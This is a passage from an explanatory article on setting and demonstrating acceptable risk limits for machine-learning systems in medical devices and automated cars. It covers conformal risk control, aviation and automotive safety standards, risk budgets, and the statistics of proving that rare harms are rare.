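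(n × R̂(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on those cases. The "+ 1" in the numerator allows for the next case having the worst possible loss. With 99 calibration cases and a limit of 10%, the average loss on them must be at most 9.1%. With nine cases, it must be zero, and with fewer than nine, no setting qualifies.

The guarantee is that the expected loss on a new case is at most α. The conditions set out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) include that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. In practice, new patients have to resemble the calibration patients. The loss must also never increase as the model becomes more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

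A reject option can satisfy the condition about caution if the loss counts wrong answers as a share of all cases, because declining more cases can lower that share but never raise it. The error rate among answered cases, however, rises whenever the model declines a case it would have got right.

Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, tested what happens when patients differ from the calibration cases. Their model outlines 12 organs on CT scans. They used conformal risk control and two stricter related methods to keep the average share of each organ that the model misses to 10% or less. With a stricter method, the limit held on scans from the original collection. On 163 scans from another collection, all of cancer patients and many taken after surgery, the model exceeded the limit for seven of the 12 organs. It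 missed an average of 30% of the duodenum on these scans, compared with 6% on the original collection.

Two of the other five organs, the adrenal glands, stayed within the limit only because the threshold was zero, which made the model mark everything as adrenal gland. For six organs, one of the stricter methods needed just 25 labelled scans from the new collection to meet the limit again with a usable threshold. Plain conformal risk control needed only 10 to 15 scans but protected individual patients less well. With 25 scans, it kept the average below 10%, but for some organs up to 17% of patients exceeded 10%, and in the worst cases the model missed almost the whole organ.

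An average error rate can also hide which people the errors affect. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 123 lung-cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. It used a related conformal method to decide which patients a system could clear without human review. The method allowed a 10% error rate, and the actual rate was 9%. After a correction for the lower death rate in this group, human review fell from all patients to 43%, but the system cleared 39% of the patients who died.

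This doesn't violate the guarantee. Patients who died made up 22.8% of the cases, so if all the permitted errors fell on them, the system could get up to 0.10/0.228 = 44% of them wrong. Calibrating separately for these patients cut the share of them cleared by the system to 1.7%, but people then had to review 96% of all patients. A separate threshold at this level needs at least nine deaths among the calibration cases, but there were only seven on average. The study is small and uses old records, and Li and colleagues present it as an audit of how the method can fail, not as a clinical validation.

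In principle, developers can make the loss reflect severity, so that the guarantee limits average harm instead of the number of errors. They can also reduce the false alarms that caution causes by building the limit into training instead of adding it afterwards. In *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), this lowered the false-positive rate in outlining tumours by 23–42% on average.

### Why a car can't simply decline

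A radiology department can cope with a model that refers 62% of cases to a radiologist, because the scans can wait. A car's camera may take ten images a second. If the car's model referred only one image in 1,000 to a person, someone would have to respond every 100 seconds on average, and the car would keep moving in the meantime.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 mph can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. It will reach the object in about 4.5 seconds. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 36 metres, so a person who takes over has to start braking within 2.9 seconds. If the car instead starts to slow down as soon as it is unsure, it can stop in time by braking at only 2.5 metres per second squared.

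The National Academies recommend this kind of hedging. A car that can't identify an object should slow down and move closer, which may let it recognise the object. At night it could also turn up its headlights. If it hits something, the lower speed makes the injury less severe. A car therefore needs a safe action for when its model is uncertain. Finding one can be difficult, since stopping in a fast lane may cause a rear-end crash, and the Cruise car did more harm by pulling over.

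### People as backup

Whether people catch a model's errors depends partly on how much they trust it. In the Johns Hopkins study, radiologists missed 8 of the 17 cancers that the tool had rated low risk but only 10 of the other 188. Misplaced trust may explain part of that difference. Doctors can also trust a model too little. In Wu and colleagues' randomised study, for example, doctors left out the model's good suggestions.

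Drivers have less time to notice a problem. At 70 mph, a car covers about 63 metres in two seconds and 313 metres in ten, so a driver who has stopped paying attention may respond too late.

A better model can make the human backup worse, because people have less reason to stay alert. Suppose engineers improve the detector in the made-up car so that it misses one pedestrian in 5,000 instead of one in 1,000. If the safety driver then relaxes and fails to catch half of the errors instead of a tenth, the probability of harm doesn't change. This is also a problem for ISO 26262's controllability ratings, which depend on how well people can respond.

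### Four safety strategies

Varshney groups safety measures from across engineering into four strategies and gives each a counterpart in machine learning:

| Strategy | Engineering example | Machine-learning counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen | Models that people can interpret, without features that don't cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | Building a structure to carry more than its expected load | Limiting the error under the worst plausible assumptions |
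| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | The reject option |
| Procedural safeguards | Training and posted warnings | Better user interfaces, and code and data that outsiders can audit |

Restricting the operating domain is a form of inherently safe design, since it removes hazards instead of managing them. Covering more cases in the training data, like using Varshney's interpretable models, is meant to prevent surprises when conditions change. Redundancy and a cautious threshold act as safety reserves. Human backup is partly safe fail, because somebody has to handle the cases a model declines, and partly a procedural safeguard, because those people need training.

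Machine-learning safety measures mostly lower the probability of harm. Their effect on severity depends on what the rest of the system does. Keeping a car off fast roads makes its collisions both rarer and less severe, while removing a misleading feature from its detector only prevents errors. Extra distance or braking power can turn a fatal impact into a minor one. A reject option, which lets a model decline to make a prediction when it is unsure, does not reduce severity by itself, but a car that slows down whenever this happens will hit people at lower speeds. Procedural safeguards mainly affect probability, although first-aid instructions can limit an injury.

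The ISO 14971 guidance ranks measures by how well they generally work. Inherently safe design comes first, then protective measures such as guards and alarms, and finally warnings, instructions and training. By that ranking, designing a car that can stop safely by itself is much better than telling drivers to watch the road.

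## How low the probability must be for a given severity

Under most safety standards, the worse a harm would be, the rarer it must be. The standards differ on whether to express this in numbers and on what to do when nobody can estimate the probability.

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sorts failures by their effect on the plane and the people in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives an upper limit for each class:

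| Class | Example of the effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the plane | About 1 in a billion |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that a plane has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of one in a billion per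 flight hour.

The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole plane. If all aircraft of one model fly a total of 100 million hours, a catastrophic failure exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of ever happening. With 100 kinds of failure at the limit, the expected number of accidents would be 10. The FAA states that its figures aren't accident targets, and keeps them because planes designed to meet them have been acceptably safe in service.

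Each step up in severity lowers the limit by a factor of 100. At their limits, a hazardous failure that kills one passenger and a catastrophic one that kills 100 each add one expected death per 10 million hours. By this measure, the limits give no extra weight to disasters. The extra weight comes from a separate rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Calculating a low enough probability also isn't sufficient if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

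Aviation rules sometimes limit severity instead of probability. A single failure in a plane's brakes must not more than double the plane's stopping distance. The FAA exempts these failures from the probability limits, partly because the circumstances vary too much to work out how often they would occur.

Engineers can't test every state that complex software could be in, so the FAA accepts a disciplined development process instead. The more severe a possible malfunction would be, the stricter that process must be.

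### Rating a hazard in a car

For cars, ISO 26262 also uses severity to decide how strict development must be, along with exposure and controllability. For each combination of a malfunction and a driving situation, engineers choose three classes:

| Factor | Lowest rated class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death |
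| Exposure | E1: the situation is very rare | E4: more than 10% of driving time |
| Controllability | C1: at least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm | C3: fewer than 90% can |

The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

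Suppose a car's automatic steering stops working on a motorway bend. The crash could be fatal (S3), and the car spends more than a tenth of its time on such roads (E4). If a driver has their hands on the wheel, perhaps 95% of drivers would correct the steering in time (C2). Without a driver, nobody can:

| | With a driver | Without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 3 |
| Exposure | 4 | 4 |
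| Controllability | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 10 |
| Rating | ASIL C | ASIL D |

Steering has to be more dependable in a car without a driver because nobody is there to compensate when it fails, even though the resulting crash is no worse.

Without a driver, the chance that a steering failure leads to a crash rises from 5% to nearly 100%, a factor of 20. Raising the rating one step, from ASIL C to ASIL D, only roughly corrects for this. For random hardware faults, such as a chip burning out, that step lowers the ISO 26262 limit tenfold, from one failure in 10 million hours to one in 100 million. A system exactly at the limit would therefore be allowed about twice as many crashes without a driver as with one.

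Those limits don't cover a trained model's mistakes. A pedestrian detector rated ASIL D must meet strict requirements for design and testing, but the rating doesn't specify how many pedestrians the detector may miss.

### Medical software: assume that it fails

IEC 62304, the main international standard for developing medical software, requires manufacturers to assume that the probability of a software failure is 1 rather than estimate it. They then assign the software a safety class according to the harm that a failure could lead to: broadly, class A if no injury is possible, B for an injury that isn't serious, and C for a serious injury or death. Class C software needs the most thorough development and documentation.

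The probability of harm can still be below 1 under this assumption. In the notation of ISO 14971, the assumption concerns the steps that lead to the hazardous situation, which may still end without injury. The Johner Institute explains that safeguards outside the software can lower the safety class. In the earlier ventilator example, the valve that releases excess pressure could justify a lower class, but rewriting the software to fail less often couldn't, because its assumed probability of failure would still be 1.

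The Johner Institute objects to assuming that software is certain to fail for any purpose other than choosing a class. Under that assumption, the calculated risk of most useful devices would be unacceptable, so manufacturers need a realistic estimate of the probability of failure when they judge risk. The standard includes a sentence limiting the assumption to classification, but the institute reports that manufacturers tend to overlook it.

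The current edition of IEC 62304 dates from 2006. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) changed the classification "to include a risk-based approach", but kept the assumption. A second edition was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), and the Johner Institute thinks it may not appear until 2029.

The draft would soften the rule. Kaestner and Furlong explain in *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304* that manufacturers would assume that the software contains defects, but could use a lower probability that a defect causes a failure if they can justify it. If they can't quantify that probability, they would have to assume the highest level. Two levels of rigour would replace the three classes, and manufacturers could use the lower one only if the software is very unlikely to contribute to harm or the harm would be negligible. Kaestner, who helps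 to write the standard, warns that the wording may change.

Newer guidance does little to solve the problem of estimating probability. IMDRF (2025), an international forum of medical-device regulators, finds no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability of software failure. It suggests that it can help to set this probability to 1 and, where possible, use other factors to estimate the probability of harm. ISO's 2026 machine-learning guide adds no requirements to ISO 14971, but it advises manufacturers to set a model's performance criteria before developing it, since test results could otherwise influence the criteria. It also distinguishes these criteria from those for acceptable risk, so a model can reach its target accuracy and still be too dangerous to sell.

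Assuming a probability of 1 makes more sense for a hidden programming error than for a model's ordinary mistakes. Nobody knows how often an undiscovered bug will cause trouble, but the Johns Hopkins researchers could count how many cancers their mammography tool rated as low risk. A manufacturer that ignored such a figure would lose useful information. But the model's error rate on patients unlike those in the study may be almost as uncertain as the effect of a bug.

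The medical rule is nearly the reverse of the fixed-severity claim, which treats probability as the factor to lower. The medical rule treats the probability of failure as unknowable and bases the amount of work developers must do on the harm a failure could still cause after outside safeguards. The two approaches can still lead to similar work, because strict development is meant to make failures rarer. But a company that wants a lower safety class has to change what happens after a failure, and the fixed-severity claim gives it no reason to try that.

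### A budget for each severity

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, argue that ISO 26262's method is a poor fit for automated driving. Several of them worked for companies developing automated driving systems. They mainly object that the standard treats exposure as a fact about the world, whereas an automated car's decisions partly determine which situations it encounters.

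If a fault limits a car's braking to 4 metres per second squared, a human driver who expects more may hit someone. An automated car that detects the fault can slow down and leave a longer gap. If it also plans its driving so that it rarely has to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, it will seldom need the braking power it has lost. The danger of the fault therefore depends on how the car drives, so engineers can't rate it until they have designed that behaviour.

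There are also too many possible situations to list, and the ratings don't account for how risk accumulates across parts. Under ISO 26262, thousands of software parts can inherit the same ASIL from one safety goal, even though each part is another way to violate that goal. If 1,000 parts each fail dangerously once in 100 million hours, there will be a dangerous failure about every 100,000 hours.

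Warg and colleagues would instead start with a limit on how often each severity of harm may occur. They divide all possible incidents into types that don't overlap and leave nothing out, such as collisions with pedestrians below 10 km/h. Each type gets a maximum frequency, which becomes a safety goal. For every severity class j, the frequencies must satisfy

Σ f(j, k) < F(j),

where f(j, k) is how often incidents of type k cause harm of class j, and F(j) is the limit for that class.

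They give no actual limits. Here is a made-up budget per 100 million hours of driving:

| Incident type | Incidents allowed | Light injuries | Serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist at 10–70 km/h | 50 | 15 | 30 | 5 |
| Hits another vehicle | 400 | 200 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 550 | 285 | 80 | 9 |
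| Limit | – | 300 | 100 | 10 |

Suppose engineers can't reduce the number of faster pedestrian collisions below 70. Deaths from them would rise from 5 to 7, and the total of 11 would exceed the limit. The engineers could prevent more collisions with other vehicles, or they could make the car brake earlier, so that 6% of the faster pedestrian collisions are fatal instead of 10%. With earlier braking, the total would be about 8 deaths, even with 70 collisions. If the people saved were seriously injured instead, there would be about 95 serious injuries, still within the limit. Engineers can therefore meet the budget by making collisions less severe, which would not help them meet a limit on the number of mistakes.

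A complete list of incident types doesn't show that a car will stay within the limits, and the shares in each row have to come from good injury data. The budget can also obscure who gets hurt. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that the public would hardly accept a design in which all the permitted deaths were children, even if the total was low. They also expect people to dislike an explicit allowance for deaths and injuries, but argue that current standards contain the same allowance in a less visible form.

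### At least as safe as a human driver

Human driving is the obvious benchmark for choosing the limits. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government concluded that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The industry calls this a positive risk balance.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that test as necessary but argue that it isn't enough. They first object that nobody can measure the net effect on deaths at the start, when it matters most. Human drivers in the United States have about one death per 74 million miles. In early 2024, robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each, so even an average human driver would probably have had no deaths over that distance. Waymo has since driven 271 million miles, in which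 the national rate would imply about four deaths, but the problem recurs with each new company or substantially new version of the software. Counts of milder crashes build up sooner, but may not predict deaths well if, for example, one bad update makes a whole fleet fail at once.

The comparison also needs human drivers in similar cars and conditions. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. A company that compares its new cars on quiet city streets with the national average gets credit for the roads, the weather and the age of the cars.

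Koopman and Widen call one version of this a risk subsidy. Suppose an average human driver has 100 crashes over some distance in an average car, and 80 in a new car with automatic emergency braking. If an automated system has 90 in the new car, switching it on increases crashes by 12.5%, even though the system looks 10% safer than the average driver in an average car.

Their other objections would apply even if everyone knew the totals. One is that the total can fall while risk shifts onto other people. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Another is that people can use a good average to excuse negligence. Suppose pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. A court wouldn't acquit a human driver who killed someone that way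 just because the driver had saved lives elsewhere, and Koopman and Widen want the same standard for the computer and its manufacturer.

They would therefore also require no net transfer of risk to vulnerable groups, almost no negligent driving, compliance with the industry's own safety standards, and action on each specific danger. They want companies to count even the crashes for which the other driver was to blame, because a robotaxi that brakes for no reason causes more crashes, though it may never be legally at fault when cars hit it from behind.

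Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation gave the best-known reply in 2017, arguing that more people would die if we waited for nearly perfect automated cars. If the cars are even 10% safer than human drivers, every year of delay allows deaths that they would have prevented. In Goodall's example, someone who keeps the cars off the road to protect 100 pedestrians has to justify 900 more deaths overall.

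This is a strong reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it assumes that the 10% is real, which Koopman and Widen doubt for the early years. It also matters whether the company could remove the extra danger to pedestrians at a reasonable cost. If it could, regulators can insist on the fix without giving up most of the benefit. The hard case is when no fix exists. The disagreement is then about whether it is fair to impose a new risk on some people to save a larger number of others.

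### Rules for automated driving

Regulators have mostly chosen a careful human driver as the benchmark instead of a number. Under the UN's regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, the system must avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could foresee and prevent. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation for automated driving in general and referred it to the forum that adopts UN vehicle rules. The draft has a similar benchmark and requires manufacturers to present a safety case and keep monitoring their cars after release.

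Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which automated cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer overall. The human-driver standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because that average includes drunk and distracted people. In 2025 the government brought forward the first small commercial pilots to spring 2026 and planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

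Koopman and Widen describe a different approach in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and no federal regulator approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk, and usually acts on a specific dangerous behaviour, such as failing to stop at stop signs, rather than a car's overall crash rate. In 2025 NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting rules and widened its exemptions for vehicles without conventional controls, but it did not set a maximum rate of harm for automated cars.

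This way of regulating addresses some of Koopman and Widen's concerns about negligence, since a good average safety record doesn't protect a company from a recall. But it works mainly after a danger has appeared on the road, as with Cruise's recall after the San Francisco collision.

### Weighing benefits in medicine

The FDA has no general table that sets a permitted probability for each severity of harm from a medical device. For a new high-risk device, US law requires the agency to weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. Its reviewers consider how severe, frequent and long-lasting the harms are, including the consequences of false positives and false negatives for a diagnostic test. They also consider how large and likely the benefits are, what other treatments exist, and how much risk patients are willing to accept.

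The same probability of the same harm can therefore be acceptable in one device and not in another. A treatment that kills one patient in 1,000 may be worth approving if it cures a disease that would otherwise kill 100 in 1,000, but not if it only removes wrinkles. Aviation's limits for catastrophic failures do not depend on the purpose of the flight.

Many AI medical devices reach the US market by an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. That older device may have had little testing in patients. The FDA can also accept some uncertainty at release and ask for more data afterwards, as it did with the Omnipod 5 insulin pump.

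## Showing that a rare harm is rare enough

Setting a limit on how often a harm may happen is easier than showing that a system stays within it. When a harm is rare, even a dangerous system will usually run for a long time without causing it. A manufacturer therefore needs either extensive testing or an argument that less is enough, and each such argument depends on an assumption that may be false.

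### The rule of three

Suppose a model has a probability p of causing some harm in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance of n cases without the harm is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean cases can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this becomes

n ≥ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p.

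Under the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 cases without a harmful error to show that a diagnostic model causes harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. A model that causes harm in exactly 1 in 10,000 cases would still pass this test by chance one time in 20.

A model whose true rate of harm is within the limit can easily fail the test. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the model passes only 22% of the time. Even at 1 in 100,000, it passes only 74% of the time.

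The amount of data needed also depends on what counts as a case. To show that a mammography tool misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 cancers, a hospital would need about 3,000 cancers with no misses. If cancers were as common as in the Johns Hopkins study, finding that many would take about 357,000 mammograms, more than three times the number of women in the MASAI trial. The hospital would also have to wait for the result, because a missed cancer may take a year or two to appear.

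### 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars' rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

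Waymo's cars have now driven that far. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and the total reached 271.3 million by the end of June. At 4 million miles a week, roughly the pace Waymo has reported, its cars would have passed 275 million in early July and reached about 360 million by early December.

But the calculation requires miles without a death, and at least three people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo:

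- In January 2025, an empty Waymo was standing in a queue in San Francisco when a speeding SUV hit the car behind it and pushed that car into the Waymo. At least two more vehicles were involved, and one person died, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-9724* (2025).
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn and giving way to a pedestrian. Another car then struck the fallen rider and drove away. This account, in NHTSA's *Report 30270-11713* (2025), also comes from Waymo.
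- In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, as reported by Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*. The Waymo was in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The best-known death in a self-driving car crash happened in Tempe in 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver hit a pedestrian.

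### What a death does to the calculation

A death doesn't send the count back to zero, but it makes the test longer. The limits below come from the same calculation as the rule of three, extended to allow for some failures:

| Harmful events seen | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Miles needed to show a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 275 million |
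| 1 | 47,000 | 435 million |
| 2 | 63,000 | 578 million |
| 3 | 78,000 | 711 million |

Three deaths in 360 million miles is a rate of 0.83 per 100 million, which is below the human figure, but the data are compatible with any rate up to about 2.2. To show that its rate is below the human one, Waymo would need about twice its estimated mileage in December, with no more deaths.

Extending a test after each failure also weakens it. If a company may extend the test twice, a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has about a 9% chance of passing at some point, instead of 5%.

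None of the three accounts of these deaths suggests that the Waymo caused the crash. Understanding AI, a newsletter that reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was due to a mechanical failure, not the driving software. However, a comparison that leaves out deaths a Waymo didn't cause must also leave out deaths that human drivers didn't cause. If that halved the human rate, Waymo would need to drive 550 million miles without causing a death.

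The benchmark is also uncertain. At the more recent national rate that Koopman and Widen use, one death per 74 million miles, the requirement falls to 222 million miles. Waymo points out that an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a fair comparison counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Doing so would raise the human rate and reduce the mileage needed, though probably by less than a factor of 1.8, since many fatal crashes involve only one vehicle. Location matters even more, as human drivers in Waymo's benchmarks have almost four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

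Outsiders can't do the calculation for most other companies, because the United States doesn't require them to report their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for improvements to the federal monitoring system.

### The limits of testing software

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that aviation demands. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered limits as strict as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets that limit takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously.

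Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around this. Engineers can extrapolate the failure rate from how quickly testers find and fix faults, but reaching such a low rate by this method still takes far too much testing. They can also have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. The calculated failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently, but experiments had found that different programmers make some of the same mistakes. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take about as much testing as showing that a single program's failures are.

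Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing, and an assessor began with no strong opinion about its failure rate. A standard Bayesian calculation then gives the chance that it survives another s hours as

t / (t + s).

For s = t, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000 without a failure, unless the assessor has other reasons to trust it.

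Since then, companies have begun to run the same software in thousands of vehicles at once. At an average of 20 mph (an assumption), Waymo's 271 million miles come to about 14 million hours. That is enough to usefully estimate a death rate near the human one, which is about one per 4.6 million hours at the same speed. But 3 billion hours is more than 200 times Waymo's total. Machine learning has also made some failure rates easier to measure, because a pedestrian detector errs often enough for engineers to count its errors. The arithmetic of 1993 still applies, and the problem of shared mistakes remains.

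### Inferring deaths from milder harms

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can estimate an injury rate much sooner. If a fraction r of injury crashes are fatal, then

death rate = injury rate × r.

The shortcut assumes that r is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. Waymo's record gives reason to doubt this, since its serious-injury crashes have fallen more than its injury crashes overall. An estimate based on the human ratio would have predicted too many serious crashes.

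That error made the cars look more dangerous than they were, but the opposite error is possible too. According to Waymo, human drivers would have had 241 intersection crashes with an airbag deployment over the same distance, and its own cars had 12. For head-on crashes the figures were 13 and 9, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Head-on crashes are especially deadly. If 5% of them killed someone, compared with 0.5% of the other airbag crashes, the 82% fall in airbag crashes would mean only a 71% fall in deaths.

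Crashes that follow from an earlier collision also fell less than most, from 30 to 19. At least two of the three deaths, those in San Francisco and Dallas, seem to have happened in crashes of this kind.

Counting every collision is even less informative about deaths. Among the collisions Waymo reported that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. A software update that prevented all of these would greatly reduce the number of collisions but prevent almost no deaths.

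### Simulation

A simulator can produce a billion miles without putting anyone at risk. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, write the estimate as

residual risk ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is 1 if simulated scenario i ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. With more runs, the average settles down, but it settles on the failure rate in the simulated world. If pedestrians step out from behind vans ten times as often in reality as in the simulator, a billion runs will give a precise estimate that is far too low. He and colleagues warn that simulation can seriously understate the risk.

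Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided all of them, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. This is encouraging evidence about the crashes that humans have. It doesn't cover crashes that only a driverless car would have, such as one caused by mistaking a frontal collision for a side collision, because those aren't in human crash records.

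### Testing the parts separately

Engineers can also test components and calculate how often the whole system will fail. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW used this approach for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The paper warns against an "approval trap", in which a company builds a car and then tries to prove its safety only by driving it.

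Its example is a car with a camera, a radar and a laser sensor that brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. A Bayesian estimate with no strong prior opinion puts their failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, so even the perfect record doesn't count as zero. If failures are independent, the chance that at least two sensors fail is

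p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1 in 90,000. To get the same estimate by testing the complete car, BMW would need about 100,000 successful stops. Testing the sensors separately therefore takes about a hundredth of the data.

The saving in test encounters depends entirely on the sensors failing independently. If some condition, such as heavy spray, makes both fail together in 1 encounter in 5,000, the true failure rate is about 18 times the calculated one. The 1,000 test encounters would have only an 18% chance of including such a joint failure. Showing that joint failures are no more frequent than the calculated rate would take about 270,000 encounters, which is Butler and Finelli's objection again. The framework assumes independence only in this first example, and includes a separate step for analysing how failures depend on each other.

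### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory offers guarantees about how much worse a model can do on new cases than on its training cases. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using these guarantees as safety evidence. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + f(H, D, δ),

where H is the set of models that the training method could have chosen, D is the training data, and f is a penalty that grows with the variety of models in H. Engineers would feed the bound into the calculation of how often a hazard occurs, and collect more data if the result was too high.

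For large networks the penalty can be enormous. In the simplest version, which applies when the errors count as 0 or 1, it is

√[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m],

where |H| is the number of possible models and m the number of training examples. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can take 2^32,000,000 forms. With a million examples, the penalty is about 3.3, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of no more than 330%. Better bounds exist, but Kaindl and Kramer acknowledged in 2020 that one of the best was still orders of magnitude away from the measured error. A test on 30,000 new cases gives a much tighter limit without any theory about the network.

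Both methods assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the data. Kaindl and Kramer's procedure can break that assumption, because engineers who respond to a poor result by adding unusual cases change the mix of training data. Kaindl and Kramer suggest defining the conditions in which a model is competent and making it decline cases outside them.

### Starting from a belief

Littlewood and Strigini allowed that an assessor may have other reasons to trust a system, such as careful design. Bayesian methods combine that trust with test results. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others developed later, the assessor states only one or two facts about their distribution of beliefs rather than specifying all of it, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution that fits those facts.

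For example, suppose an assessor has confidence θ that a model's failure probability is no higher than ε, and wants to show that it is below a limit p. In the least favourable case, the failure probability is exactly ε with probability θ and just above p otherwise. After n clean cases, the confidence that it is below p is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

With ε = 1/100,000 and p = 1/10,000, reaching 95% confidence takes:

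| Initial confidence θ | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is 90% confident at the start needs about a quarter as many cases as the rule of three requires. This is reasonable if the 90% is based on, say, how similar models have performed. But a new type of model may have no such record, and the company proposing the number often benefits from a high one. Conservative inference protects against a badly chosen distribution, but not against an inflated starting confidence, θ.

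### When the model changes

All of this evidence is about a particular version of the software. An annex to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, allows engineers to use a program's record in service as evidence, but Kaindl and Kramer note that this applies only if the software has not changed at all. Retraining a neural network can change its answer to any input.

Waymo combines miles from all its software releases, arguing that safety researchers commonly do so and that splitting the data would make the estimates less precise. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of the whole programme so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the version now on the road. If a company releases an update every six weeks and drives 4 million miles a week, each version accumulates 24 million miles, less than a tenth of what Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires.

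Updates are often necessary because new dangers keep appearing. In May 2026, after more than 220 million miles of driving, Waymo recalled its software over flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads the car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. Moving to new roads raises the same problem as new software. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that Waymo's data come only from urban roads the company had already mapped.

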